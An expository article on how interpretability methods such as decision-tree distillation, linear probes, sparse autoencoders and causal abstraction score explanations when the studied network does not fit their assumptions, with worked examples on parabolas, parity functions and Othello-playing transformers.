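# What Interpretability Methods Report When a Model Does Not Fit Their Assumptions

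## Explanations as fitted models, and what it means for the target not to fit

Interpretability research tries to describe, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into the next. Researchers call these intermediate lists activations. Anyone who has the weights can inspect the arithmetic, so in one sense, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a network. They still lack a description short enough to understand.

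Each interpretability method describes a network in a fixed form, such as a small decision tree or a direction in the space of activations. The set of explanations a method can return is its hypothesis class, and the network, or the part of it under study, is the target. Sometimes no member of the hypothesis class describes the target well. Statisticians call this misspecification, or misfit, and have studied it for decades in ordinary regression. The method normally still returns an explanation of the usual form with a score attached, and the reader has to work out from the score whether anything is wrong.

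### Four methods and their scores

Tree distillation replaces the network with a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about single input features (is the patient's age at most 50?) with an output at the end of each branch. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) estimate the distribution of inputs, draw new inputs from it and record the network's output on each. They then add questions one at a time, each chosen to best separate inputs with different outputs, until the tree reaches a preset size. The usual score is fidelity, the share of held-out inputs on which the tree and the network give the same output. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) applies tree distillation to the controllers of communicating agents, fitting trees of limited depth to 100,000 recorded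 decisions and computing fidelity on 20,000 others.

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from one layer's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) describes a probe that computes $\text{softmax}(Wh+b)$, where $h$ is the activation vector and softmax turns raw scores into probabilities. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ but does not change the network. Researchers score the probe by its accuracy on held-out examples. For a numerical property, they fit a linear regression and report R squared, the share of the property's variance that the regression predicts. According to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), researchers often take a high score to mean that the layer contains the property in readable form, and a low score to mean that the property is absent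 or unusable.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no property chosen in advance. It rebuilds each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $f$, together with its direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), is a latent. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the usual set-up, which has many more latents than activation dimensions and a training loss equal to the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many latents. The standard score is explained variance, which *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes as 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the error $x-\hat{x}$ to the variance of $x$, with both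 variances summed over dimensions. This score means little without the number of active latents, because a dictionary with two latents per coordinate, one for its positive part and one for its negative part, reconstructs every vector exactly without explaining anything about the activations. Some researchers therefore add a behavioural score. *Aligned Training* (2026), for example, measures how well the language model still predicts the next token when the reconstructions replace its activations.

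Causal abstraction begins with an algorithm that a researcher proposes. Geiger and colleagues use a task with two pairs of shapes, where the right output is True if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. If the base input is two triangles followed by a triangle and a square, the output is False. The researcher then runs the network on a source input whose second pair matches, copies the part of its state that supposedly stores "second pair matches", and pastes it into the base run. If the network works as the algorithm does, the output flips to True. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps whose outcome the algorithm predicts correctly.

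To know what to copy, the researcher needs an alignment map, an invertible function that locates the algorithm's variables in the activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a linear map to raise IIA. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the map as dividing the transformed activation vector into one block of dimensions per variable, plus a spare block for whatever is not in the algorithm.

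### The task framework and residual risk

Although these methods and their scores look different, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes them in a common form. (The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that predicted social emotion.) The paper treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model used to answer questions about the network. An interpretability task has three parts: a distribution $\mu$ over questions, a hypothesis class $\mathcal{E}$ of allowed explanations, and a measure $D$ of how far a surrogate's answer is from the true one.

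Write $\mathfrak{C}$ for the network together with its inputs, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ for the true answer to a question $q$, and $S_e(q)$ for the answer that explanation $e$ gives. The expected error of $e$ is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

The expected error $L_\mu(e)$ is the average difference between the two answers over randomly drawn questions. The explanation $e^*$ with the lowest expected error in the class is the best-in-class explanation. Its error, $\min_{e\in\mathcal{E}} L_\mu(e)$, is the residual risk. In this framework, misfit means a high residual risk. The ingredients for each of the four methods are as follows.

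| Method | Hypothesis class | Question | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree distillation | Trees up to a set size | What does the network output on this input? | 1 if wrong, 0 if right | Fidelity: 1 minus expected error |
| Linear probe | Linear maps from one layer | What value does the property have, given these activations? | Classification or squared error | Accuracy or R squared |
| Sparse autoencoder | Dictionaries of a set size, few latents active | What is the activation vector on this input? | Squared distance | Explained variance: 1 minus error relative to total variance |
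| Causal abstraction with DAS | Linear alignment maps for one proposed algorithm | What is the output after this swap? | 1 if wrong, 0 if right | IIA: 1 minus expected error |

A method works from finite data and an imperfect search, so it returns some $\hat{e}$ that is usually not $e^*$. Its error has two parts:

$$L_\mu(\hat{e}) = \underbrace{L_\mu(e^*)}_{\text{residual risk}} + \underbrace{L_\mu(\hat{e}) - L_\mu(e^*)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

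The reported score estimates the sum. If the sum is low, the residual risk on those questions must also be low, because it can't exceed the sum. A high sum can mean either that nothing in the class fits or that the search missed something that does. Linear probes are the easiest case because, as Alain and Bengio point out, their training problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. If a probe fails with enough data, no other choice of $W$ and $b$ would succeed. The other three methods have no such guarantee. Tree growing is greedy and never revisits an early question, and both SAE training and DAS can settle on a solution that is not the best available.

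### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four things that people tend to lump together when they call an explanation fragile. The most familiar, estimation error, includes variation across random seeds and datasets, as well as findings that would vanish under a proper correction for multiple tests. Bastani and colleagues measured it by extracting ten trees from the same kind of model, a random forest that predicts diabetes risk. With 2,000 samples per split, two trees agreed on an average of 52% of corresponding nodes, compared with 67% with 20,000 samples. Bastani and colleagues also proved that the extracted tree converges on one fixed tree as the sample grows.

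The fixed tree in that theorem is the one the greedy procedure would build from unlimited data, and the proof holds whether or not this tree resembles the model under study. More data reduces the estimation error but doesn't fix misspecification, where even the best admissible explanation answers the questions badly.

Whether a class of explanations is misspecified always depends on the limits placed on the class. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest has an exactly equivalent single tree. That tree has zero error by construction, but its size depends on the forest, so it may be too large for a person to read. If the size is capped, the tree may no longer match the forest exactly.

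Non-identifiability can occur even when the fit is perfect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network in which an input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Suppose an explanation is a set of nodes that reproduces the output when all other nodes are held at 0. Then $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and the pair all have zero error. Preferring the smallest explanation rules out the pair but cannot decide between $A$ and $B$, which are interchangeable. If the explanation must also predict the output under interventions on each node, only the pair still has zero error. For example, when $A$ is forced to 1, the real output is 1 on every input, but the explanation that names only $B$ still predicts $X$.

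The remaining failure is a mismatch between the claim and the measured quantity. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of a classifier that predicts a model's refusal of harmful requests from a layer's activations. This is evidence that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, since an earlier layer might encode some other concept that influences both the activations and the refusal. Tree distillation can lead to the same mistake. Bastani and colleagues write that a tree which approximates a model well mirrors its computation, but fidelity compares only final outputs, not the steps in between. Even a perfect IIA can mislead. The paper that introduced DAS reports perfect alignment with a variable for lexical entailment (whether one word's meaning implies another's), but also reports that the aligned representation breaks down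 further into representations of the words' identities.

The paper on dead salmons considers non-identifiability the deepest of these problems and spends most of its argument on it. Its remedies conflict, though, when the target does not fit. When many predictive explanations fit equally well, the paper's main advice is to restrict the class of admissible explanations. The minimum risk over a smaller class can never be lower and will often be higher, so a restriction that leaves exactly one best explanation may also raise the residual risk, and that explanation may be a poor one.

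### A straight line through a parabola

A method can return an explanation even when none in its class fits well, because it selects the one with the lowest error, however large that error is. In practice, such an explanation nearly always exists. *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) makes this precise for linear regression. It defines the slope and intercept as the coefficients of the best linear approximation to the data, and these exist for almost any joint distribution of inputs and outputs, whether or not the true relation is a line.

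However, the best approximation has larger errors in some regions in exchange for smaller errors in others. This tradeoff depends on how often inputs fall in each region, so the approximation changes when the input distribution changes. Buja and colleagues show that, for a fixed underlying relation, the fitted coefficients depend on the input distribution if and only if the relation is nonlinear.

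The function $y=x^2$ shows how far this can go. Let the inputs be uniform over an interval with midpoint $m$ and half-width $w$, and write $x = m+u$, where $u$ is the distance from the midpoint. Then

$$x^2 = m^2 + 2mu + u^2$$

The term $2mu$ is already a straight line. The term $u^2$ is the same on both sides of the midpoint, so it has no correlation with $u$ and no line can capture any of its variation. The best slope is therefore $2m$, and the error left over is the variance of $u^2$, which is $4w^4/45$. Since the variance of $2mu$ is $4m^2w^2/3$, the share of variance that the line captures comes to

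$$R^2 = \frac{15m^2}{15m^2+w^2}$$

| Inputs uniform over | Slope | Intercept | R squared | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | −1/6 | 0.94 | 0.006 |
| 1 to 2 | 3 | −13/6 | 0.99 | 0.006 |
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.089 |

Every row is correct. The data are noiseless and unlimited, and the arithmetic is exact, so there is no estimation error. Yet the same function yields a strong effect, an effect three times as strong, and no effect.

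The line has the same mean squared error in the first two rows, 1/180, yet R squared rises from 0.94 to 0.99. This is because $y$ varies more between 1 and 2, so the same error is a smaller fraction of the total variation. R squared and explained variance are both relative measures, and either can improve without the explanation getting any closer to the target. On the narrow interval between 1 and 1.1, the line's R squared is 0.9998, which agrees with the remark by Buja and colleagues that a model is more likely to look well specified over a narrow range.

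A sequel by Buja, Berk and colleagues, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), extends the point from straight lines to regression in general. It defines a fitted quantity as well specified if it does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. The slope of the line through the parabola fails this test because it changes with the interval, which two of the three rows are enough to show. Someone who had fitted the line on a single interval would have had no second slope to compare.

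Misfit also blurs the division between estimation error and residual risk. If we fit one line to five random points from the parabola and another to five new points, the lines differ even though the points contain no noise, because each sample weights the curve a little differently. If the relation were linear, both samples would give the same line. Instability across repeated fits can therefore be partly a symptom of misfit, even though it looks like a shortage of data. The same applies to distilling a network with deterministic outputs into trees. The labels contain no noise, so any variation between trees comes from the choice of inputs and from the search.

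### What a reader of the report sees

The most damaging outcome is a wrong answer that looks reliable. A line fitted between 1 and 2 has a slope of 3 and an R squared of 0.99, so a reader would naturally conclude that each unit of $x$ adds 3 to $y$. That is adequate for predicting $y$ inside the interval, but it is wrong as a description of the function. At $x=-2$ the line gives about −8, while the true value is 4. The R squared doesn't reveal this error because it is calculated only over the interval used to fit the line.

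Over the interval from −1 to 1, the misfit causes the regression to find no relation between $x$ and $y$, even though $x$ determines $y$ completely. The result shows only that no linear function of $x$ predicts $y$ on these inputs. In early probing studies that Belinkov quotes, researchers took a probe's low accuracy to suggest that the network does not represent the property. That inference also assumes that a network which represents a property does so in a form the probe can read.

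Sometimes the misfit is visible in the residuals, the differences between the data and the fitted model. Between 0 and 1, the line runs below the curve by 1/6 at both ends and above it by 1/12 in the middle. Plotting these errors against $x$ shows a curved pattern that noise would not produce. An SAE also leaves a residual on every input, the vector $x-\hat{x}$, which can be inspected. Residuals that look like noise are weaker evidence of a good fit than they seem. Buja and colleagues cite results by Mammen which imply that, in models with many input variables, the residuals tend to look the way the model assumes the errors are distributed, whatever their true distribution. This matters for probes on modern networks, which often have thousands of input variables.

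A middling score is the hardest to interpret. With inputs uniform from −1 to 1.7, the line through the parabola has a slope of 0.7 and an R squared of 0.50, which a reader could easily mistake for a moderate linear effect in noisy data. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a decision tree with 100 leaves to imitate a network that reconfigures a power grid. The tree matched the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, and agreement rose to 99.9% when any of the top three actions counted as a match. The training labels were three random draws per state from the network's action probabilities. The mismatches in the other 21.7% of states could therefore come from a tree that is too small, noise in the labels, or states in which the network barely prefers one action to the next. Belinkov raises the same difficulty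 for a probe that scores 87.8, which could be high or low depending on what it is compared with, such as the same probe's score on a randomised copy of the network.

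## A decision tree fitted to a function that no small tree computes

Small decision trees are simple enough that, for some functions, we can work out by hand how well the best one could do. This makes tree distillation a good first case of a method whose hypothesis class contains nothing that fits. Tree distillation goes back at least to 1995, when Craven and Shavlik introduced the TREPAN algorithm. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes how TREPAN labels examples with the trained network's predictions, adds artificial examples when real ones are scarce, and grows a tree on the result. Later methods follow the same outline.

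### How the tree grows

The algorithm of Bastani and colleagues draws its inputs from a mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to the training data. It starts with a single leaf that gives every input the network's most common output, and chooses each question by how much it reduces the mixing of different outputs. Gini impurity measures this mixing. If the network outputs 1 on a share $p$ of a group of inputs, the group's impurity is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0 when all the outputs agree and 0.5 when they are evenly split. The gain of a question is the group's impurity minus the average impurity, weighted by size, of the two groups the question creates.

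Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, describe a fictional bank that gives credit only to elves who earn more than 10 coins a month. In a sample of six elves and four ogres, three elves and two ogres earn that much, so three of the ten get credit and the impurity is 0.42. Splitting on salary lowers the average impurity to 0.24, while splitting on species lowers it only to 0.30. The tree therefore splits on salary first and species second, which reproduces the bank's rule exactly. A different sample could have produced an equally exact tree that splits on species first.

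The order of the questions matters when someone limits the tree's depth. A tree limited to one question uses only salary. It matches the bank's decision for eight of the ten creatures but does not show that the bank rejects every ogre. Wilhelm and Zweig prove that a bank that can choose the sample can push the species question below any depth limit a regulator sets.

Questions deep in the tree are also harder to choose well, because a node near the bottom receives only a small fraction of the training data. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) notes that the lower parts of a tree tend to overfit unless the training set is exponentially large compared with the depth. Bastani and colleagues address this with active sampling, which, for each leaf that might be split, draws new inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf and labels them with the network.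 An older method draws from the whole distribution and discards the inputs that don't reach the leaf, which leaves few for the deep leaves.

The algorithm splits the leaf with the highest gain, giving more weight to leaves that receive more inputs, and repeats until the tree reaches a preset size or no split has any gain. Other methods grow a large tree and then prune the branches that add little. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) instead stops early, when the best available split improves the fit by less than a set fraction. The last step in all these versions is to report the fidelity.

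Extracted trees often match the network closely. Bastani and colleagues extracted trees from neural networks that classify breast cancer, skin disease and prostate cancer cases, and reported fidelities between 0.84 and 0.997, measured by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Their convergence theorem does not explain this close match, because it puts no limit on how often the tree disagrees with the network. The theorem also assumes that no two questions tie for the highest gain. Bastani and colleagues consider such ties very unlikely in practice.

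### Parity

The parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of its $k$ input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network computes it exactly, and the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Any path through the tree with fewer than $k$ tests leaves at least one bit untested. Flipping that bit changes the parity but leaves the input in the same leaf, so the inputs in the leaf pair off, one odd and one even. The leaf's output is therefore right for exactly half of them.

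Every tree of depth below $k$ therefore has a fidelity of 50%, the same as a tree with no questions. An exact tree has to test all $k$ bits on every path, so it needs $2^k$ leaves, which is 1,024 for $k=10$. In that case, a leaf reached by testing all ten bits is right on its single input, and every other leaf is right on half of its inputs, so a tree with 100 leaves agrees with the network on at most 55% of inputs.

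Greedy growth fails even when the limits would allow an exact tree. Half of the outputs are 1, and splitting on any one bit leaves both groups evenly divided, so the gain is zero. It stays at zero on every path until only one bit is left to test. With unlimited data, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues would therefore stop at the root and return a constant, even for two bits, where an exact tree has only four leaves.

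If the depth limit is below $k$, the 50% error is residual risk, because no tree within the limit does better. If the limit is $k$ or more, the residual risk is zero and the same 50% is estimation error. The reported fidelity is the same in both cases. With a finite sample, some gains are slightly positive by chance, and the algorithm splits on the largest, so repeated runs produce different, meaningless trees. The convergence theorem does not apply, because all questions have the same true gain.

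Parity is easy to describe in words, but a small tree can't compute it, and making the leaves more expressive helps little. Herbinger and colleagues study trees with a linear model in each leaf. Such a leaf computes parity exactly only when at most one bit remains untested, so a tree for ten bits would still need 512 leaves.

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) ask more generally which functions have accurate shallow trees. They prove that if the set of questions allowed at the tree's nodes is reasonably simple, there are only three cases. In the first, trees of any size fail to get arbitrarily close to the function. In the second, accurate trees always exist, but no single depth is enough for every input distribution. In the third, one fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

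Bressan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs 1 inside a ball and 0 outside it. Trees cannot approximate this function if each question may concern only one coordinate. If a question may ask which side of any flat plane a point lies on, accurate trees exist, but Bressan and colleagues expect them to get deeper as the inputs concentrate near the ball's surface. If no inputs fall within some margin of the surface, a single depth is enough however the inputs are distributed. Parity on ten bits also falls into this third group, but its tree has a depth of ten, so even the best of the three outcomes doesn't guarantee a tree that a person could read. Bressan and colleagues point out that the analysis by Bastani and colleagues doesn't bound the required depth and treats it as a setting the user chooses.

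### A misfit confined to a few inputs

At least pure parity gives itself away, since 50% on an evenly split output is plainly chance. The score is far less informative when the misfit affects only some inputs. Suppose that one feature marks a special region containing 4% of inputs. Outside it, the network's output matches a small tree. Inside it, the output is the parity of ten other bits. A distilled tree can be exact outside the region and must guess inside it, so its fidelity is

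$$0.96 \times 1 + 0.04 \times 0.5 = 0.98$$

A tree with 98% fidelity, which most readers would accept as a description of the network, drops to $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$ when the same two models are evaluated on a population in which half of the inputs fall in the region. Fidelity drops because the region now has more weight in the average.

Measuring fidelity separately at each leaf can reveal this problem with little computation. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about explanations, estimates the probability that the network gives the same output as the tree on inputs that reach a given leaf. In the example, the leaf for the special region would have a fidelity of 50% and the others 100%. The check depends on the tree having a leaf for that region. If the region is defined by a combination of features that the tree never separates, the errors spread over many leaves, and the fidelity of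 each may look acceptable.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a similar drop in real data, using linear surrogates instead of trees. Eshbaugh defines a network's linearity score as the R squared between its outputs and those of the best linear model trained to imitate it:

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

where $f$ is the network and $g$ the linear surrogate. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices on the middle 80% of the income range. The linearity score was about 0.65 there and in the top tenth of incomes, but only 0.29 in the bottom tenth.

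### How many samples distillation needs

The usual response to a disappointing tree is to sample more inputs. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, works out when this can help. In this theory, the distillation algorithm has full access to the network but doesn't know the input distribution, from which it only receives samples. If the hypothesis class can match every network in the family under study to any desired accuracy, Boix-Adserà calls this perfect distillation. The number of samples needed for an error of at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is then at most

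$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon} \right\rceil$$

For an error of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, that makes 300 samples, however complicated the networks are. The theorem ignores computing time. If the number of possible inputs is finite, distillation needs no samples, because perfect distillation then means the class already contains an exact copy of each network's function.

When no explanation in the class matches the model exactly, an algorithm can only aim to come within $\epsilon$ of the best one, and there is no general guarantee that it can. Boix-Adserà constructs a case with $2m$ possible inputs in which every algorithm needs at least $m/(20{,}000\,\epsilon^2)$ samples. With a million possible inputs and $\epsilon$ at 1%, that is 250,000 samples. Every candidate explanation in the construction is wrong on exactly half of the possible inputs, so the algorithm has to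 use the samples to find a candidate whose mistakes fall on the rarer inputs. For some infinite classes, no finite number of samples is enough.

For small trees, unlike these artificial classes, standard learning theory gives a finite bound on the number of samples needed. The bound grows with the richness of the class and with $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon$. But it only guarantees a tree nearly as good as the best small tree, and for parity the best small tree is no better than a constant.

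Boix-Adserà also proposes an algorithm that uses a network's activations to extract a decision tree. It assumes that the network computes some decision tree and that its activations linearly represent every partial path of that tree. A partial path is a condition such as "bit 3 is 1 and bit 7 is 0". It is linearly represented if some weighted sum of the activations, with weights that are not too large, equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The algorithm starts with conditions on single bits and keeps those that a linear probe can read from the activations. It then extends each of these by one bit, probes again, and assembles the best tree it can from all the conditions it has kept.

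If both premises hold and the inputs are uniformly random bits, the algorithm finds a tree that matches the network as closely as desired, in polynomial time. Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks trained to compute random trees over 100 bits. For random trees of depth 5, the extracted trees were right on 97% to 100% of inputs when the search kept the 1,000 most readable conditions at each level, and on 69% to 81% when it kept only 10.

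An ordinary network is not guaranteed to meet either premise unless its designers trained it to resemble a tree. The algorithm still finishes and returns a tree when the premises fail, because the limit on how many conditions can survive holds whether or not the network computes a tree. If the network does not compute a small tree, the result is close to the best tree that can be built from the surviving conditions, but there is no bound on how far that tree is from the network. If the network does compute a small tree but doesn't represent its paths linearly, the search can discard a condition that belongs in the tree and never examine the longer conditions that build on it. Fidelity would be low in either case, and a researcher couldn't tell from the score which premise had failed.

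A different form of explanation can work where trees fail. Boix-Adserà describes an older result for networks whose output depends on only $k$ of their $d$ input bits. An algorithm that can choose which inputs to run the network on can identify those bits and tabulate the function exactly, with a number of runs that grows with $k\log d$ and $2^k$. For the parity of 10 bits out of 100, the table would have 1,024 rows, as many as the exact tree has leaves. But the algorithm also gives a short, useful list of the ten relevant bits, which greedy splitting has no way to find.

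### Stable trees

Researchers often check an extracted tree by repeating the extraction and seeing whether they get the same tree. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) turns this check into a statistical test at every node. The method draws artificial inputs, labels them with the model under study and finds the split with the highest gain. For each other candidate split, it then estimates the probability that a fresh sample would rank that split first. If these probabilities add up to more than a set tolerance, the method draws more inputs and tries again, up to a cap. Because the uncertainty in a gain shrinks with the square root of the sample size, confirming a lead half as large between two splits takes four times as many inputs.

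Getting the same tree from repeated distillations can take a very large number of inputs. Zhou and colleagues first simulated data from a process that is almost a tree, trained a random forest on it (a model that averages many trees), and distilled the forest 100 times into trees with five levels. They got the same structure every time only when they allowed up to a million inputs per split. They then used the answers of 836 patients to an 88-item questionnaire for severe depression. With up to 500,000 inputs per split, the same tree appeared in 86 of 100 runs. That tree uses at most five answers per patient, and its predictions match the forest's about 90% of the time.

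This tree is stable, but it leaves out part of what the forest computes. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the forest's predictions vary within each leaf by more than chance differences in its training data would explain. In their real-data examples, the trees reached the depth limit while this variation was still distinguishable from noise, and they conclude that trees of more than five levels would still uncover real signal. They could run this test because statisticians have worked out how random forest predictions vary from one training sample to another. Zhou and colleagues know of few comparable results for other kinds of model.

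Repeating an extraction measures estimation error but not residual risk. In the example with 4% parity, the questions that matter outside the special region have clear gains, so every run could return the same tree, which would be wrong on half of the inputs inside the region. With pure parity, all questions tie, so the test never settles and the method reaches its cap at the first node. Reaching the cap is a warning, but not a specific one, since two nearly interchangeable features also produce a tie. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot show whether a retrained model would yield a different tree, because it holds the model fixed.

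### Same outputs, different reasons

Even when a tree and a network agree, they may do so for different reasons. Eshbaugh's experiments show one way to infer too much from high fidelity. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate reached a fidelity of 0.92 to a network. The network explained 87% of the variance in actual costs, and a linear model trained directly on the data explained 78%, but the surrogate explained only 67%. A surrogate can therefore imitate a network closely and still lose all of the network's advantage in accuracy over a simple model. The size of the loss is probably due in part to this particular network. If all the figures refer to the same inputs, the surrogate can do worse than the direct linear model only because some of the network's errors are linear in the inputs, and here those errors would make up most of the network's total error.

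In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well a language model standing in for another matches its reasons for an answer. They asked eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes". They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how the preference changed, which shows how much the answer depended on that sentence. Across pairs of models, the median R squared was 0.72 for the preferences and 0.45 for the effects of deletions.

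Part of this gap arises because the first number pools two sets of questions. Two models that usually answer correctly will both lean towards "yes" on one set and "no" on the other, which alone produces a high correlation. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the R squared for preferences was 0.66 overall, but 0.42 and 0.35 within the two sets. When Chlenski and colleagues included only questions that both models got right, the gap could reverse. The study still gives good grounds for not inferring shared reasons from shared predictions, but its headline numbers exaggerate the contrast. The same comparison is possible for simpler surrogates. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) describes work that compares how much weight a surrogate and the original model give to each feature, and calls the result internal fidelity.

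In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants would flee or reoffend, then fitted explanations to its predictions with and without access to those features. Their data covered about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, with 37 features each. Both the model and the explanations were sets of nested if-then rules, which are closely related to decision trees. An explanation that could use race and gender reached a fidelity of 98.9%. One that could not use them, but included prior jail terms and missed court dates, reached 98.2%. A third, which could use none of these four features, still reached 97.3%.

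Withholding the features reduced fidelity so little because other features in the data carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the reduction can be zero. If two features are always equal, a model that uses only the first and an explanation that uses only the second can agree on every input. Even so, 9.1% of the law students who saw the model's actual rules said they would trust the model enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw the explanation with 98.2% fidelity.

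Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, ran related attacks on neural networks and other models, with decision trees among the explanations. They required the explanation to treat two groups more equally than the model did, without withholding any feature. With logistic regression as the explanation, they could cut the apparent unfairness by more than half while keeping fidelity above 81% on criminal records and above 90% on three other datasets. Fidelity was about as high for people whose data was not used to fit the explanation. They conclude that changes in fidelity alone are not a workable way to detect the manipulation.

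In the bail example, an auditor could change only a defendant's recorded race and run the model again. The explanation without race predicts that the output will not change. Ordinary held-out records cannot be used to test this prediction, because race and its correlates vary together in them. An auditor who cannot run the model has fewer options, but can test statistically whether a dataset lacks features that the model used. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) proposes such a test and applies it to the records that the news organisation ProPublica published about COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. It finds that the records probably lack at least one important feature.

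### What fidelity can certify

A fidelity score does support one firm conclusion. Suppose an analyst runs the tree and the network on 300 fresh inputs, drawn independently and not used to grow the tree, and finds no disagreement. If the true rate of disagreement were 1% or more, the probability of this result would be at most

$$(1-0.01)^{300} \approx 0.049$$

The analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that the tree and the network disagree on fewer than 1% of inputs. This conclusion doesn't depend on how the network works or how the tree was grown. The number 300 also appears in Boix-Adserà's theorem because both calculations concern the chance that a sample contains no inputs from a set of a given probability. With six mismatches in 300, the analyst could claim only that the disagreement rate is below about 4%.

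The conclusion holds only for the distribution that supplied the 300 inputs. If the network's parity region contained 0.4% of inputs instead of 4%, the tree would disagree with the network on 0.2% of inputs and have a 55% chance of passing the test without a mismatch. If it passed, the certificate would be correct for that distribution, but the tree would be wrong a quarter of the time in a population with half of its members in the region.

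Guaranteeing that the tree matches the network on every input would require proving that they compute the same function. With ten bits, a computer can try all 1,024 inputs, but the general problem is much harder. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that even deciding whether a single tree is equivalent to a collection of trees is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

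## Linear methods that report a variable as absent: Othello boards and stored sequences

A linear probe's low accuracy doesn't always mean that a network does not represent the variable, though researchers have been readier to draw that conclusion than to decide that a network computes nothing because a small decision tree matches it badly. Two studies of small networks show how the inference from low probe accuracy can fail. In one, the researchers probed for a variable slightly different from the one the network used. In the other, the network stored the variable its researchers were looking for, but in a form that no linear method could decompose.

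### Black and white, mine and yours

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc turns over any line of opposing discs that it traps against another disc of its own colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of the squares played, without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

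Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs already on the board, so Li and colleagues trained probes to read the board from the activations. For each square, a probe chose black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong on 20.4% to 23.1% of squares, depending on the layer, not much better than the 26.7% to 28.9% they got on a copy of the network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7% on the trained network but never below 25% on the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represents the board, the representation has no "simple linear form".

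Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained network but labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was wrong on only 0.4% of squares at the best layer.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error, 2022 paper | Lowest error, 2023 paper |
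|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | – | 0.4% |

A little algebra explains why such a small change matters so much. For an occupied square, let $m$ be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't. Let $t$ be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The colour, with black as +1 and white as −1, is then

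$$c = m \times t$$

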